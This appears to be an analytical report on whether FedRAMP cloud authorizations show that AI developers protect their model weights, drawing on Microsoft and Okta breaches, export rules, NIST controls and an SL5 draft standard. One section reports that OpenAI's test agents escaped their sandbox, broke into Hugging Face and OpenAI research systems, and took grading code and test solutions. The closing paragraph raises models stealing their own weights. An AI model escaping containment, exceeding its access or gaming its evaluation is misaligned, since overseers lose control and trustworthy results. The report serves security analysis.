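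Microsoft disclosed a separate intrusion in January 2024. A group that the US government has attributed to Russia's foreign intelligence service broke into sensitive corporate email accounts. Microsoft added in March that the group had also gained access to some of its source code, which is more like weights than what the company lost in the other intrusion. The Board's review didn't cover this intrusion, so much less about it is public, but the Board cited it as further evidence that Microsoft hadn't made security enough of a priority. The Government Community Cloud was authorized throughout this intrusion too.

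### Okta's source code

Okta runs login services for other organizations. Their employees sign in once, and Okta confirms their identity to the other software they use. Okta received a FedRAMP Moderate authorization for its Identity Cloud in April 2017.

In early December 2022, GitHub, which hosted Okta's source code, warned the company about suspicious access. Okta (2022) investigated and concluded that someone had copied the code for its Workforce Identity Cloud, the product that handles employee logins. It said the intruder hadn't reached the service or any customer data, and that the theft didn't affect customers, including its FedRAMP and Defense Department customers. Okta said it "does not rely on the confidentiality of its source code" to keep its services secure.

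If Okta's account is right, this is the closest of these incidents to a theft of model weights, because the company lost property it had spent years building while its government customers lost nothing.

Okta didn't say whether its FedRAMP assessment covered the copied repositories. Under the current scope rule, a repository that supplies code to a government service probably belongs in the assessment because of the risk of tampering. Okta reviewed recent changes to make sure nobody had altered the code. It also restricted access and replaced its GitHub credentials, which would have made further copying harder but couldn't undo the copying that had already happened.

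About three months later, Okta (2023) announced a FedRAMP High authorization for a newer product, Okta for Government High. The theft didn't prevent the authorization, but much of the assessment had probably taken place before the theft, and the public doesn't know whether the officials involved discussed it.

The officials may well have been right to go ahead. If the security of an agency's logins doesn't depend on keeping the code secret, the theft is mostly Okta's problem. By the same reasoning, an official could authorize an AI service a few months after someone stole its model weights, as long as the agency's prompts and files were still safe.

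### Okta's support system

Okta had a second breach in 2023, this time in its customer support system. Bradbury (2023), then Okta's chief security officer, wrote in *Unauthorized Access to Okta's Support Case Management System* that an intruder had access from September 28 to October 17. The intruder used a service account, which is an account for software instead of a person. The account's password had been saved in an employee's personal Google profile, which the employee had signed in to on a work laptop. Bradbury thought the intruder most likely got the password by breaking into that Google account or one of the employee's personal devices.

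An intruder opened files belonging to 134 Okta customers. Some were recordings of browser activity that customers had sent so Okta could diagnose a fault, and these contained live login tokens. The intruder used the tokens to take over sessions at five customers.

One customer, the password-manager company 1Password, reported suspicious activity on September 29, but Okta took more than two weeks to find the cause. Its investigators were looking at the log entries created when someone opens a file from a support case. The intruder had instead used a tab listing all the files, which created a different kind of entry. Okta found the account only after another customer, BeyondTrust, sent it an internet address that the intruder had used.

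The stolen password was Okta's own secret, but most of what the intruder used it to take belonged to customers. The case is therefore less useful than the source code theft for judging how well Okta protects its own property, and more useful for judging what can be inferred from an authorization about the rest of the company.

Okta first said that the breach involved less than 1 percent of its customers. On November 29, it announced that the intruder had also downloaded a list of everyone who used the support system, mostly just names and email addresses (Krebs on Security, 2023). According to Bradbury's *October Customer Support Security Incident*, the download affected all customers of the company's two main product lines except those in its FedRAMP High and military environments. Those environments had a separate support system, which the intruder never reached.

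Okta's authorized environment stayed secure while an intruder was inside another part of the company. Its designers deserve credit for that, and FedRAMP's requirements may have contributed to the decision to separate the support systems. An agency could therefore have been right to trust Okta for Government High even though Okta's defenses in general did not merit trust at the time.

But Okta also offered its Moderate platform, which by that March had 270 authorizations in the FedRAMP Marketplace, according to Okta. Bradbury's list of exceptions doesn't include that platform's customers, so their names and addresses were presumably on the stolen list. If so, the breach exposed customer details from one of Okta's authorized services but not the other.

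It is debatable whether the shared support system belonged in the assessment of the Moderate platform. Under today's definitions, the list of names and addresses probably wouldn't have put the system in scope. But it should have been in scope if agencies on the Moderate platform sent Okta recordings containing live tokens. Bradbury didn't say whether any of the 134 customers were agencies.

Okta's customers in the High environment were protected because Okta kept their support records in a different system from everyone else's. This is encouraging for agencies but less so for AI developers, who usually can't separate their model weights this way because their research networks and commercial services also need copies.

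### OpenAI's agents

The intruders in OpenAI's July 2026 incidents were AI agents whose hacking abilities the company was testing in an environment that was supposed to be isolated. SC Media's *FedRAMP director warns tech companies against selling to federal agencies* (2026) reported that the agents escaped, exploited unknown flaws to break into parts of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and retrieved solutions to the test.

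*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the independent evaluator METR, found that about 700 agents had joined the attack and that their main aim seemed to be learning how the test was scored. On July 19, five agents also ran commands on OpenAI's own research computers, changed the evaluation's settings and retrieved private grading code, according to an OpenAI statement quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026).

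The agents took test solutions from Hugging Face and grading code from OpenAI. SC Media mentions no theft of model weights or loss of agency data. OpenAI needed to keep the grading code from the agents taking the test, as a teacher does with an answer key, but their taking it from the grading system was far less serious than a competitor or a foreign government obtaining a frontier model.

This makes the incident a weak example of a company losing its secrets. It is more interesting because it happened on OpenAI's research computers, which a developer can usually leave out of a FedRAMP assessment. Software there was able to run commands and read files without permission. A skilled human intruder might have done the same, but might not have been able to reach the weights, which may be on different machines with much stronger protection.

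OpenAI also wouldn't have had to report the incident to FedRAMP unless it was likely to affect agency data. The certification remained in place, and in August OpenAI added the GPT-5.6 models, one of which had taken part in the attack, to the government version of ChatGPT, as Kelley reported.

FedRAMP's director, Pete Waterman, responded to the attack in July by saying that companies that can't fix dangerous vulnerabilities quickly shouldn't be allowed to sell to federal agencies. Under FedRAMP's new framework, providers should deal with serious flaws in internet-facing systems within two to four days, according to SC Media. Some companies had complained that they didn't have the resources.

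Waterman's demand makes sense as a response to the threat of AI-driven attacks on the services agencies use. Faster repairs would help a company in Hugging Face's position, and might make it harder for an agent to escape a test environment through a known flaw. They would help less against undiscovered flaws, like those the agents used. They also wouldn't settle how much access a developer should give an experimental agent.

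### What happened to the authorizations?

All three companies appear to have kept their authorizations. Microsoft's Government Community Cloud is still certified, now as Class C. A Class C service certified on April 26, 2017 also remains in good standing with FedRAMP. It is very probably Okta's, because Okta says it received its Moderate authorization that month. ChatGPT was still certified in early November 2026.

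This outcome is most surprising in Microsoft's case, because the Cyber Safety Review Board had concluded that the intrusion "should never have occurred". But Microsoft had fixed the specific problems by early July 2023. It had cancelled the key, corrected the token check, issued new signing keys from a system it considered safer and improved its monitoring. An agency could reasonably have decided that its mail was safer with Microsoft in August than in April. The government would also have found it very hard to stop using Microsoft's email, for the same reasons that made GCC High difficult to reject.

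The Board wanted FedRAMP to have an option short of revocation. It recommended special reviews, in which federal security experts would examine an authorized service after an especially serious event and suggest improvements. FedRAMP would then consider the results when deciding whether to continue the authorization. The Board also recommended that FedRAMP periodically re-evaluate its older packages, giving more attention to services that had become widely used.

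Four months after the Board finished its review, Young issued memorandum M-24-15, which provided for special reviews. *Highlights from OMB M-24-15*, by Coalfire, one of the firms that had assessed GCC High for Microsoft, explains that the FedRAMP Board has to approve each special review and set a short deadline for it. A working group of experts from across the government conducts the reviews.

A special review could give agencies much better evidence than the original assessment, because the reviewers would know which failure to look for. But it would still cover only the authorized service. If the power to order one had existed when Okta lost its source code in December 2022, there would probably have been little reason to use it, since Okta said its government customers were unaffected.

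The public label also does not record breaches. The status line for Microsoft's service in the FedRAMP Marketplace gives the date in 2014 when it was certified, and that date is the same today as it was before Storm-0558 opened any mailboxes.

### What can so few cases show?

The Microsoft and Okta cases show that a company with an authorized service can still lose its own secrets. That doesn't make the authorizations worthless, and Okta's High environment is a reason to think that at least some of the required separation works.

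The known cases are also an unrepresentative sample of thefts because of how they were discovered. The State Department raised the alarm about Storm-0558, and GitHub and 1Password each raised it about one of Okta's two breaches. The State Department and 1Password were customers that had noticed an intruder in their own accounts. Customers can often detect a theft when someone uses what was stolen against them, but they are unlikely to notice that a vendor's property has been copied. Known cases therefore probably include too many thefts like that of Microsoft's key and too few like a theft of model weights.

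Prosecutions sometimes reveal that a company has lost its own secrets. On January 29, 2026, a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. According to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he stole thousands of pages of confidential information about Google's AI technology for the benefit of China. Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) reported that the documents concerned AI chips and that he took them to build a startup in China. Axios' *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets for China* (2026) reported that he faced up to 15 years in prison for each espionage count and 10 for each theft count.

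Ding's theft resembles a theft of weights in that an employee took valuable AI secrets belonging to the company itself. But counting it as a theft from an authorized vendor would require a record of which Google services held FedRAMP authorizations while he was copying the documents. The verdict also doesn't establish how good Google's controls were, since even a careful company can hire someone who steals from it.

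More cases like these wouldn't show whether authorized vendors are safer than others. Suppose 20 of 200 companies with authorized services had lost important secrets, compared with 60 of 200 similar companies without them. Authorization would then be a good sign, but if the numbers were reversed, it would be a bad one. Either way, a researcher looking for authorized companies that had lost secrets could find at least 20.

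No one can tell from these few incidents whether companies with authorized services lose their secrets more or less often than other companies. A fair comparison would have to count the companies that lost nothing, estimate the thefts that nobody has discovered or disclosed, and account for size and fame. Microsoft, for example, attracts both government customers and foreign spies because so many important people use its products, so it could suffer more attacks than an obscure competitor even if its defenses were better.

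## Why does an authorization not show that model weights are secure?

Developers publish very little about how they protect their model weights, so readers are tempted to rely on an authorization instead. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on promises they had made in 2023 and 2024, using only what each company had published by the end of 2024. The score for protecting unreleased weights covered security practices for the weights, a program to detect insider threats, and limits on which employees could access the weights. Companies averaged 17 percent on this commitment, their lowest average on any of the eight. Eleven scored zero, and none got full marks.

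A zero meant that the researchers had found no adequate public documentation, so a company with excellent defenses could score zero if it did not describe them publicly. Some of the companies barely develop models. Still, a customer can easily find a FedRAMP label but will often find nothing about how a developer protects its weights.

### What developers have written

It is hard to find a developer that cites a FedRAMP authorization as evidence that its weights are safe. Amazon and Microsoft both have authorized services, but in four documents from 2023 to 2025 they explained how they protect weights without citing an authorization. Two companies are a small sample, and others may have been less careful about what they treat as evidence.

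Companies invited to Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 answered questions about their safety practices. One was about protecting systems and information, including model weights, from "theft, damage or loss". Amazon's answer in its *AI Safety Summit* (2023) statement describes safeguards that cover the weights of its Titan models. For example, a second engineer had to inspect any code before it was added, and a team of former law enforcement personnel investigated possible misbehavior by staff. Amazon mentioned "third-party independent assessments" only in a separate answer about protecting customers' content. A hurried reader could easily assume that those assessments also covered Titan's weights, but Amazon never claimed this.

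Amazon came closer in its Frontier Model Safety Framework, a policy for models that could help people cause severe harm, for instance with chemical weapons. Amazon promises to prevent unauthorized access to these models' weights. It begins the description of its security by citing the trust of its customers, "including the most security sensitive organizations like government, healthcare, and financial services".

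That is an appeal to reputation, but Amazon also describes safeguards for the model files themselves. It encrypts them using a key management system certified under the federal standard FIPS 140. Employees must belong to an approved group and log in with a hardware token to open the files. Amazon also cites an outside review of its claim that no person can get into the core of its servers.

Unlike a FedRAMP certification, the FIPS certificate covers an encryption component that stands between a thief and the weights. But a thief who took over an approved employee's session might not need to break the encryption.

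The questionnaire for the G7's voluntary AI developer reporting scheme has separate questions on general cybersecurity and on protecting model weights. Microsoft's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) lists certifications only under the general question. It names SOC 2, two international security standards, and "other programs", which presumably include FedRAMP.

Microsoft says it encrypts model weights in storage and in transit, applies stricter controls to highly capable models, and gives employees access only when they need it. It also named a team that looks for insider threats. Wang and colleagues had found that only Anthropic disclosed an insider-threat program by the end of 2024, so asking Microsoft directly seems to have produced new information. Amazon's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) answers the same question about weights by referring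 readers back to the company's framework.

Readers mostly have to take these companies' word for their safeguards against theft. That is a fairer criticism than saying the companies answer questions about theft with a FedRAMP certificate, which they don't.

Amazon's product announcements are worded more loosely. AWS's *OpenAI GPT, OpenAI GPT OSS, and NVIDIA Nemotron models on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) announced in June that the models "are now FedRAMP High" approved in Amazon's government cloud. The approval is for Amazon's service, but the sentence makes it sound as if FedRAMP had vetted the models. AWS claimed only that the models meet the standards "required for government workloads", which concerns how the government can use them.

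### How a government rule used FedRAMP High

The nearest thing to an official example is the AI Diffusion Rule, published in January 2025 by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that controls exports. The rule restricted exports of advanced AI chips and of the weights of certain advanced models. Companies that BIS approved as trusted data center operators could avoid applying for a license for each chip shipment. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) summarized the conditions for approval, including "compliance with FedRAMP High for chips and data security". On its own, that phrase suggests BIS would have accepted a FedRAMP authorization as proof of good security.

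The rule itself required the data centers to follow NIST's control catalogue in a way consistent with FedRAMP High, and it added nine further controls. BIS did not offer to accept an existing authorization instead. It also told companies to treat the weights of advanced models as an information type rated high for confidentiality, integrity and availability under FIPS 199. An independent assessor with FedRAMP High experience would have had to attest to all this every year.

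In effect, BIS added the row for weights that the permit assistant's table lacked, so an assessor would have had to ask who could read the weights. BIS also fixed the rating at high, regardless of how much a theft would harm a particular agency.

Other requirements dealt with theft more directly. Companies had to store the weights on devices that no other organization used. They also had to review every interface through which someone could access the weights, determine how fast it needed to send data, and cap it at that rate. If someone could still extract the weights within six months at that rate, the company had to restrict the interface to a narrow, thoroughly reviewed set of functions. Extracting a one-terabyte file in six months would require a rate of about 63 kilobytes per second.

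So BIS applied FedRAMP High's requirements to weights and added more. This is good evidence that the officials who wrote the rule didn't think an ordinary FedRAMP High authorization would be enough.

The security requirements were never tested in practice. Companies had until January 2026 to meet them, but in 2025 BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). BIS may not have completed the rescission, because CustomsMobile's copy of the regulations, *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748*, still listed these provisions when checked in June 2026.

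### Four substitutions

Suppose an official at the Department of Agriculture authorizes a loan system that uses the government service of Tarn, the imaginary AI developer. Someone who hears about this might reason as follows:

- Premise: The official accepted the risk to Agriculture of running a system that uses Tarn's service.
- Conclusion: Tarn can stop a foreign intelligence service from copying its model weights.

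To get from the premise to the conclusion, the reader has to make four substitutions, each of which needs evidence that the authorization doesn't supply:

| The authorization concerns | The conclusion concerns | Evidence that would connect them |
|---|---|---|
| One system | The whole company | Tarn protects every copy of the weights about equally well |
| Federal customer data | Model weights | Assessors treated the weights as information to keep secret |
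| Risk to the agency | Risk to Tarn or the public | Someone estimated what a theft would cost them |
| A risk the official accepted | Resistance to a particular attacker | Testers tried to steal the weights as that attacker would |

#### From one system to the whole company

The assessors examined Tarn's government service and whatever else was likely to affect agency data. But a thief can take any copy of the weights, so they are secure only if Tarn protects them across the whole company. Tarn might guard its research workstations as carefully as its government service, but the reader would have to learn that from another source. With Claude in Amazon's government cloud, the reader would also have to draw a conclusion about Anthropic from an assessment of Amazon.

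#### From federal data to weights

In 2026, Amazon announced the same FedRAMP High approval for OpenAI's main GPT models, whose weights are secret, and for GPT OSS, whose weights anyone can download. Claude and Llama show the same pattern, but this comparison is cleaner because one developer made both sets of models.

Amazon may well guard the secret weights far more closely, and OpenAI has good reason to insist on it, but customers can't tell from the approval whether it does. BIS, by contrast, exempted weights that developers deliberately publish, since rules against theft would make no sense for them.

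#### From the agency's risk to everyone else's

Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that someone will steal Tarn's weights within a year, and that a theft would cost Agriculture $1 million, mostly for checking its own data and perhaps finding another supplier. Agriculture's expected loss is then $100,000, which is easy to accept if the service saves the department several million dollars.

If the chance of theft is 10 percent and a theft would cost Tarn $5 billion, the company's expected loss is $500 million. The public's loss depends on what the thief does with the model, and no one in the process has to estimate it. The official has made a good decision for Agriculture, even though everyone else might find that chance of theft intolerable. The official was free to consider harm to the Nation too, but a reader can't tell whether the official did so.

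#### From accepted risk to resistance

Whether model weights are secure depends on the attacker, because a defense that stops an opportunistic employee may not stop an intelligence service. An official who accepts a system's risk when granting an authorization doesn't have to name an attacker that the system can stop.

The level of risk wouldn't reveal much about the defenses either, because risk combines harm with likelihood. Even a reader who learned that the official had put Agriculture's expected loss at $100,000 couldn't work out the chance of theft. The figure could come from a 10 percent chance of losing $1 million or a one-in-100,000 chance of losing $10 billion.

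Even a low chance of theft doesn't show that model weights are hard to steal, because the chance also depends on who is trying to steal them. Thieves may ignore a badly guarded model because it isn't worth stealing.

BIS's rule would have supplied some of the missing evidence. It rated the weights high regardless of what an agency stood to lose, which addressed two gaps in an authorization: it focuses on federal data rather than weights, and on harm to the agency rather than wider harm. But the rule's security requirements were for data centers, so they might not have covered a copy on a researcher's laptop. BIS also told companies to consider the "capabilities, intentions, and opportunity of an adversary", but it didn't specify an attacker that they had to be able to stop. Even a perfect report from the assessor would therefore have left it unclear whether a foreign intelligence service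 could get the weights.

### Is the inference a category error?

A category error is treating something as a kind of thing it isn't. Asking whether the number seven is asleep is a category error, and no observation could answer the question.

Only the substitution of resistance for accepted risk is strictly a mistake of this kind, because accepting a risk is a decision, and a decision can't be resistant to attack. The other three substitutions are more ordinary changes of subject. For example, a reader who concludes that all of Tarn is secure because its government service is secure has generalized from a part to the whole. That inference is risky, but its conclusion makes sense and could be true.

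The label does fit someone who reads the authorization as a statement about weights, such as "the government has certified that Tarn's model is safe from theft." Nobody in the process certified that. The mistake resembles the one that led FedRAMP to rename its authorizations, but it is much less well documented.

Someone else might infer, more modestly, that because Tarn got one of its services through a demanding assessment, it probably has competent security staff who probably protect the weights too. This person knows that no one assessed the weights and is treating the authorization as indirect evidence, as a diner might take a clean dining room as slight evidence of a clean kitchen. An authorization is some evidence of weight security if companies that guard their weights well are more likely to have one than companies that don't. Whether they are is a factual question, and this person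 could get it wrong while still understanding what the authorization covers.

The assessors never looked at Tarn's central weight store, and mentioning this is one way to tell the two apart. The person who thought the government had certified the weights has to give up that claim, while the other has little to revise because they never assumed the assessors looked there.

By this test, Amazon's remark about its government customers' trust is relevant but weak evidence of how well the company protects its models, because agencies chose Amazon mainly to protect their own data.

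### When experts recommend the same controls

The best argument that an authorization shows model weights are secure is that experts recommend the same controls for protecting them. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) sets out practices for developers of the most advanced models. For protecting weights, it points to the high-impact baseline of NIST's control catalogue, SP 800-53. FedRAMP High used the same baseline, so a developer that has passed an assessment against it seems to have done what the experts recommended.

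But they ask developers to apply the controls to the systems that hold the weights. One principle, for example, is that people should have access only to the information they need for their jobs. Tarn might follow it in its government service by keeping engineers out of farmers' loan applications. To follow it in its central weight store, Tarn would have to decide which researchers need to copy the whole model, and refuse the rest. Tarn could protect the loan applications perfectly without ever trying to limit who can copy the weights.

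A control's settings also matter, because a setting that suits agency data may not suit weights. In 2026 FedRAMP removed most of the settings it had added to NIST's baselines, and it now expects providers to choose their own, so two systems can meet the same requirement in different ways. For instance, Tarn might set an alarm to go off when someone downloads a thousand conversations, but that alarm would not go off if someone downloaded the weights as one enormous file.

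A better version of the argument is that Tarn's government service holds a copy of the weights, so if that service meets the high-impact baseline, Tarn has applied the recommended controls to at least one system that holds them. This is correct, and it is probably the most that an authorization can directly show about weights. The argument also applies to real services, such as Amazon's government cloud, which runs Claude under a FedRAMP High authorization.

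But the recommendation also covers the other copies of the weights, and the assessors of this one were mainly concerned with agencies' data. The argument also applies only to services assessed at the High level. OpenAI's government version of ChatGPT is authorized at Moderate, so its authorization doesn't show that OpenAI meets the experts' recommended baseline, even for the copy in that service.

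A developer that wanted to use the recommendation as evidence could have an outside assessor check the high-impact controls on every system that stores its weights, and publish the assessor's conclusion. The developer wouldn't have to reveal much. Barrett and colleagues accept that developers can leave details such as vulnerabilities out of public documents, especially if auditors can see them. Wang and colleagues point out that each of the three practices they looked for had been disclosed by at least one company, which suggests that others could disclose more without helping thieves.

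### An authorization meant for developers

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a report from the research organization RAND, outlines a federal authorization for AI developers themselves, which an extension of FedRAMP could administer. The report presents this as one possible program that would need new policy from OMB, which implies that the government had not yet created an authorization aimed at developers' own security.

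OSIbeyond's *CMMC Is Getting an AI Upgrade* explains that the defense act signed in December 2025 directs the Pentagon to write a cybersecurity framework for AI. The framework will extend CMMC, the program under which the Pentagon checks its contractors' security, and the act lists model weights among the technology it covers. An assessment under the framework could provide the direct evidence about weights that a FedRAMP certification lacks, but its value will depend on which systems and attackers the Pentagon considers.

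## How well would the required controls protect model weights?

Suppose Tarn's assessors agree that they must assess the copy of the weights in its government service, and the service earns a Class D certification. Tarn then has to meet FedRAMP's version of the high baseline in NIST SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls. The 2023 version had 410 controls, according to Elevate Consult's *FedRAMP Controls*. Many of them would hinder someone trying to copy a file as large as the weights.

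How much they would get in the way depends partly on Tarn. NIST wrote the catalogue for every kind of system, so it left blanks for each organization to fill in. The control on stored data, for instance, requires Tarn to protect "the following information at rest", and Tarn then names the information. (Class D exists only as a Rev5 certification, the type that uses these controls.)

### Eight controls and their blanks

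| Control | What Tarn must do | What Tarn decides |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege (AC-6) | Give people and programs only the access their tasks require | Which tasks require access to the weights |
| Logging (AU-12) | Record chosen events on every component that can log them | Which events to record |
| Boundary protection (SC-7) | Monitor and control traffic at the edges of the service and at key points inside it | What traffic to allow |
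| Encryption at rest (SC-28) | Encrypt stored information | Which information to encrypt |
| Personnel screening (PS-3) | Screen people before giving them access | When to screen them again |
| Physical access (PE-3) | Check that people are authorized before they enter the building | Which entrances to control, and how |
| Monitoring (SI-4) | Watch for attacks and unauthorized connections | What to look for, and with what tools |
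| Penetration testing (CA-8) | Have testers attack the service | Which parts they attack, and how often |

Some controls protect everything on a system, so they would protect the weights even if nobody at Tarn had thought about them. FedRAMP's *Rev5 Control Guidance* requires phishing-resistant logins, so a thief who tricked an engineer into revealing a password couldn't get in with the password alone. Locks on the building also protect everything inside. According to myctrl.tools' *PE Physical and Environmental Protection*, providers at the old High level also had to control physical access to the system itself and monitor who reached it, which would make it harder to steal a drive.

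Other controls protect only what the provider names. Tarn could fill in the blank in the encryption control with "agencies' conversations and files" and leave the weights unencrypted. An assessor might object, but couldn't settle the argument by pointing to the control's text. Even if Tarn encrypted the weights, ordinary servers would have to decrypt them to run the model, so encryption works well against someone who steals a disk but much less well against someone who has taken over the running server.

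Least privilege could be the most useful control if Tarn applied it strictly. Tarn could decide that only one program, and no engineer, needs to read the weights file, but it could also decide that forty engineers need the file for debugging and defend that as necessary for their work. NIST has a more specific control for restricting access to stores of particular kinds of information, which would suit a weight store well, but FedRAMP's *Access Control (AC)* doesn't assign it to any class.

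Class D includes a control called "Prevent Exfiltration", but FedRAMP's *System and Communications Protection (SC)* only requires providers to prevent the exfiltration of information and to test this at intervals they choose. Tarn could meet the requirement with software that scans outgoing messages for Social Security numbers but wouldn't detect a file of model weights. A daily limit on how much data any server can send would protect the weights, but the control doesn't require one.

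A one-terabyte file takes a little over two hours to send over a one-gigabit connection, so if Tarn's staff review the logs each morning, they might not discover an evening theft until the day after it finished. The logs would still help identify the culprit, because FedRAMP requires evidence of who carried out certain actions, including the "sending, or receiving of data". But a developer can't recall stolen weights, so Tarn needs an alarm that goes off within minutes, and it has to decide for itself to set one.

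NIST's monitoring control requires organizations to adjust their monitoring when there is a change in risk to their "operations and assets, individuals, other organizations, or the Nation". NIST left this longer list of possible victims out of the impact levels. An assessor could cite it when asking whether Tarn watches for theft of its own property, but the control doesn't require it to.

FedRAMP's *Personnel Security (PS)* requires screening for Classes B to D but doesn't specify what the screening must include. A check for criminal convictions would miss an employee whom a foreign intelligence service recruited last month. No class includes NIST's control on citizenship, but FedRAMP requires providers to document any nationality requirements for accounts or state that they have none. An official who read that a provider had none would at least know to ask about foreign engineers, whom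 Microsoft's security plan for GCC High didn't mention.

A penetration test could provide the most direct evidence about the security of the weights, if Tarn told the testers to try to steal them. Testers assessing a government service are more likely to go after the government's data. The strength of the evidence also depends on the testers' skill and time. If two consultants fail to copy the weights in two weeks, that is some evidence of protection against opportunistic hackers, but very little evidence of protection against an intelligence service that can spend a year trying.

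### Why FedRAMP stopped filling in the blanks

Until 2026, FedRAMP itself filled in most of the blanks in the controls. According to Cloudaware's *PE-3 Physical Access Control (L)(M)(H)*, a copy of the old High requirement, providers had to use access control devices "AND guards" at their facilities. According to Cloudaware's *PS-3 Personnel Screening (L)(M)(H)*, the old screening rule required a new investigation in the fifth year for people in high-impact positions of public trust, but none for people in low-risk positions.

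FedRAMP now sets values for only 15 controls. None of them is specific to model weights, and two refer to federal customer data. FedRAMP's *Initial Outcome of Rev5 Baseline RFCs (RFC-0026 through RFC-0030)* (2026) explains that almost no providers tried to exceed the old minimum values. If FedRAMP required something every 30 days, providers promised to do it every 30 days, even when they did it daily for their commercial customers.

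The change probably took away little direct protection for weights. FedRAMP had taken most of the old values from standards that the Defense and Homeland Security departments agreed on before they used commercial clouds, so nobody had chosen them with AI models in mind. The greater loss is that services are now harder to compare. Anyone who knew that a service was authorized at High used to know that its data centers were supposed to have guards. Now they would have to see the values in the provider's private package.

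Many packages probably still contain the old values, because services with existing Rev5 certifications don't have to switch until their first independent assessment completed in 2027 or later.

### RAND's security levels

None of the eight controls comes with a named attacker that it has to stop. Researchers at RAND started from the attacker instead. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo, Lahav and colleagues identified 38 attack vectors, or ways to steal weights, ranging from compromised passwords to bribed employees. They sorted attackers into five classes by the resources they could devote to an operation, and defined five security levels to match:

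| Level | Strongest attacker a developer could probably stop | Rough scale of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy opportunities | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime groups and malicious insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state hacking organizations on routine operations | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
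| SL5 | The same organizations on their top priorities | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

The top budget is a million times the bottom one. Thieves can also choose among the 38 vectors, so a developer with excellent encryption but careless hiring is still vulnerable to an attacker who can recruit employees.

The terms SL1 to SL5 come from this report, and later work builds on them.

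### What the top level would take

The most detailed attempt to specify SL5 comes from the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit that works with security staff from AI developers, government and data center companies. In March it published a first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). The draft assumes an attacker like the one in RAND's top class, with the equivalent of 1,000 people working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. These people have expertise years ahead of public knowledge and can use infrastructure and access that a state has built up over decades.

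The draft is an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, which means that it keeps NIST's controls, fills in some of the blanks and adds guidance. Its authors wanted to show the difference from existing baselines instead of restating them. That makes it possible to go through their main demands and check what Class D already contains:

| Demand in the SL5 draft | NIST control | In Class D? |
|---|---|---|
| Isolate every system that can read the weights in a "weight enclave" | SC-7(21) | Yes, but the provider chooses what to isolate |
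| Use hardware to limit how fast data can leave an enclave | SC-7(10) | Yes, but the provider chooses the method |
| Cut the whole network off from outside networks | SC-7 | Yes, but it allows outside connections |
| Require two people to approve sensitive operations on the weights | AC-3(2) | No |
| Keep the AI chips' encryption keys where the host computer can't read them | SC-28(3) | No |
| Put a pair of interlocking doors at every entrance | PE-3(8) | No |

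Half of these demands specify details that Class D leaves open. Tarn could build a weight enclave, call it an isolated component, and satisfy both FedRAMP and this part of the draft. The other half exceed anything FedRAMP requires. For example, Anthropic's promise of two-person approval for sensitive operations in Claude for Government is stricter than the FedRAMP High baseline.

The list of gaps is also incomplete, because the task force began with measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips.

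#### Inside a weight enclave

An enclave contains the systems that need direct access to the weights, including those that train or run the model. Only code that the developer has tested and cryptographically signed can run there, and engineers can't write or try out code inside. The forty engineers with debugging access would instead work elsewhere on the network, where they could send requests to the model but not open its files.

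Each enclave has to fit in a single facility. If a developer wants to move data out faster than the limit allows, staff must carry it on encrypted physical media. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that these requirements might make it infeasible to train one model across several distant data centers.

An AI accelerator, the specialized chip that does most of a model's calculations, normally sits in a host computer that sends it data and instructions. An intruder who takes over the host may be able to read the weights from the accelerator's memory. Under the draft, the weights would stay encrypted until they were inside the accelerator, and the accelerator would block the host from reading its memory even if an intruder fully controlled the host.

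Developers can't buy all of this yet. In March, Thiergart and colleagues wrote that NVIDIA's Blackwell chips still depended on the host's processor to isolate memory, and that chip makers' security claims excluded physical attacks. Chip makers have to design new protections into a chip years before anyone can install it.

#### The speed limit

The speed limit is the simplest of these ideas, and BIS's export rule used a version of it. If the hardware let only 10 kilobytes per second leave Tarn's enclave, copying one terabyte of weights would take a little over three years. The limit works even if a thief has secretly taken over every computer inside, as long as the weights have no other way out.

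This defense depends on the model being much larger than the output people need from it, as Thiergart and colleagues point out. Ten kilobytes per second is roughly 1,700 English words per second, which might be enough for a research team. But if 10,000 government employees were each receiving ten words a second, the service would need about 600 kilobytes per second. At that rate, a thief who could use the whole connection would have the weights in 19 days. Tarn would need additional defenses, such as software that detects when the output isn't English.

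#### A cloud service can't be cut off from the network

The ban on outside connections is a bigger problem, because agencies have to reach a commercial cloud service like Tarn's from their own networks. Under the current draft, the copy of the weights in that service could never meet SL5, however well Tarn filled in FedRAMP's blanks.

Thiergart and colleagues had in mind a developer that is close to automating AI research and gets more value from using its best model internally than from selling access to it, so they weren't trying to design a cloud service. Such a developer could keep that model inside the isolated network and sell a weaker one to agencies. Agencies would then learn very little about the defenses around the stronger model from a FedRAMP assessment of the weaker model's service.

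#### How far to trust the draft

The draft is version 0.1 and lists serious reservations about itself. It questions whether a private company can vet employees well enough to keep out a foreign intelligence service, even if the company rescreens the people closest to the weights every 13 months, and it says government help may be necessary. The draft also includes no measures specifically for AI models that try to steal their own weights, although it says many of the same defenses should help. That omission looks more important now than it did in March, because OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment in July.

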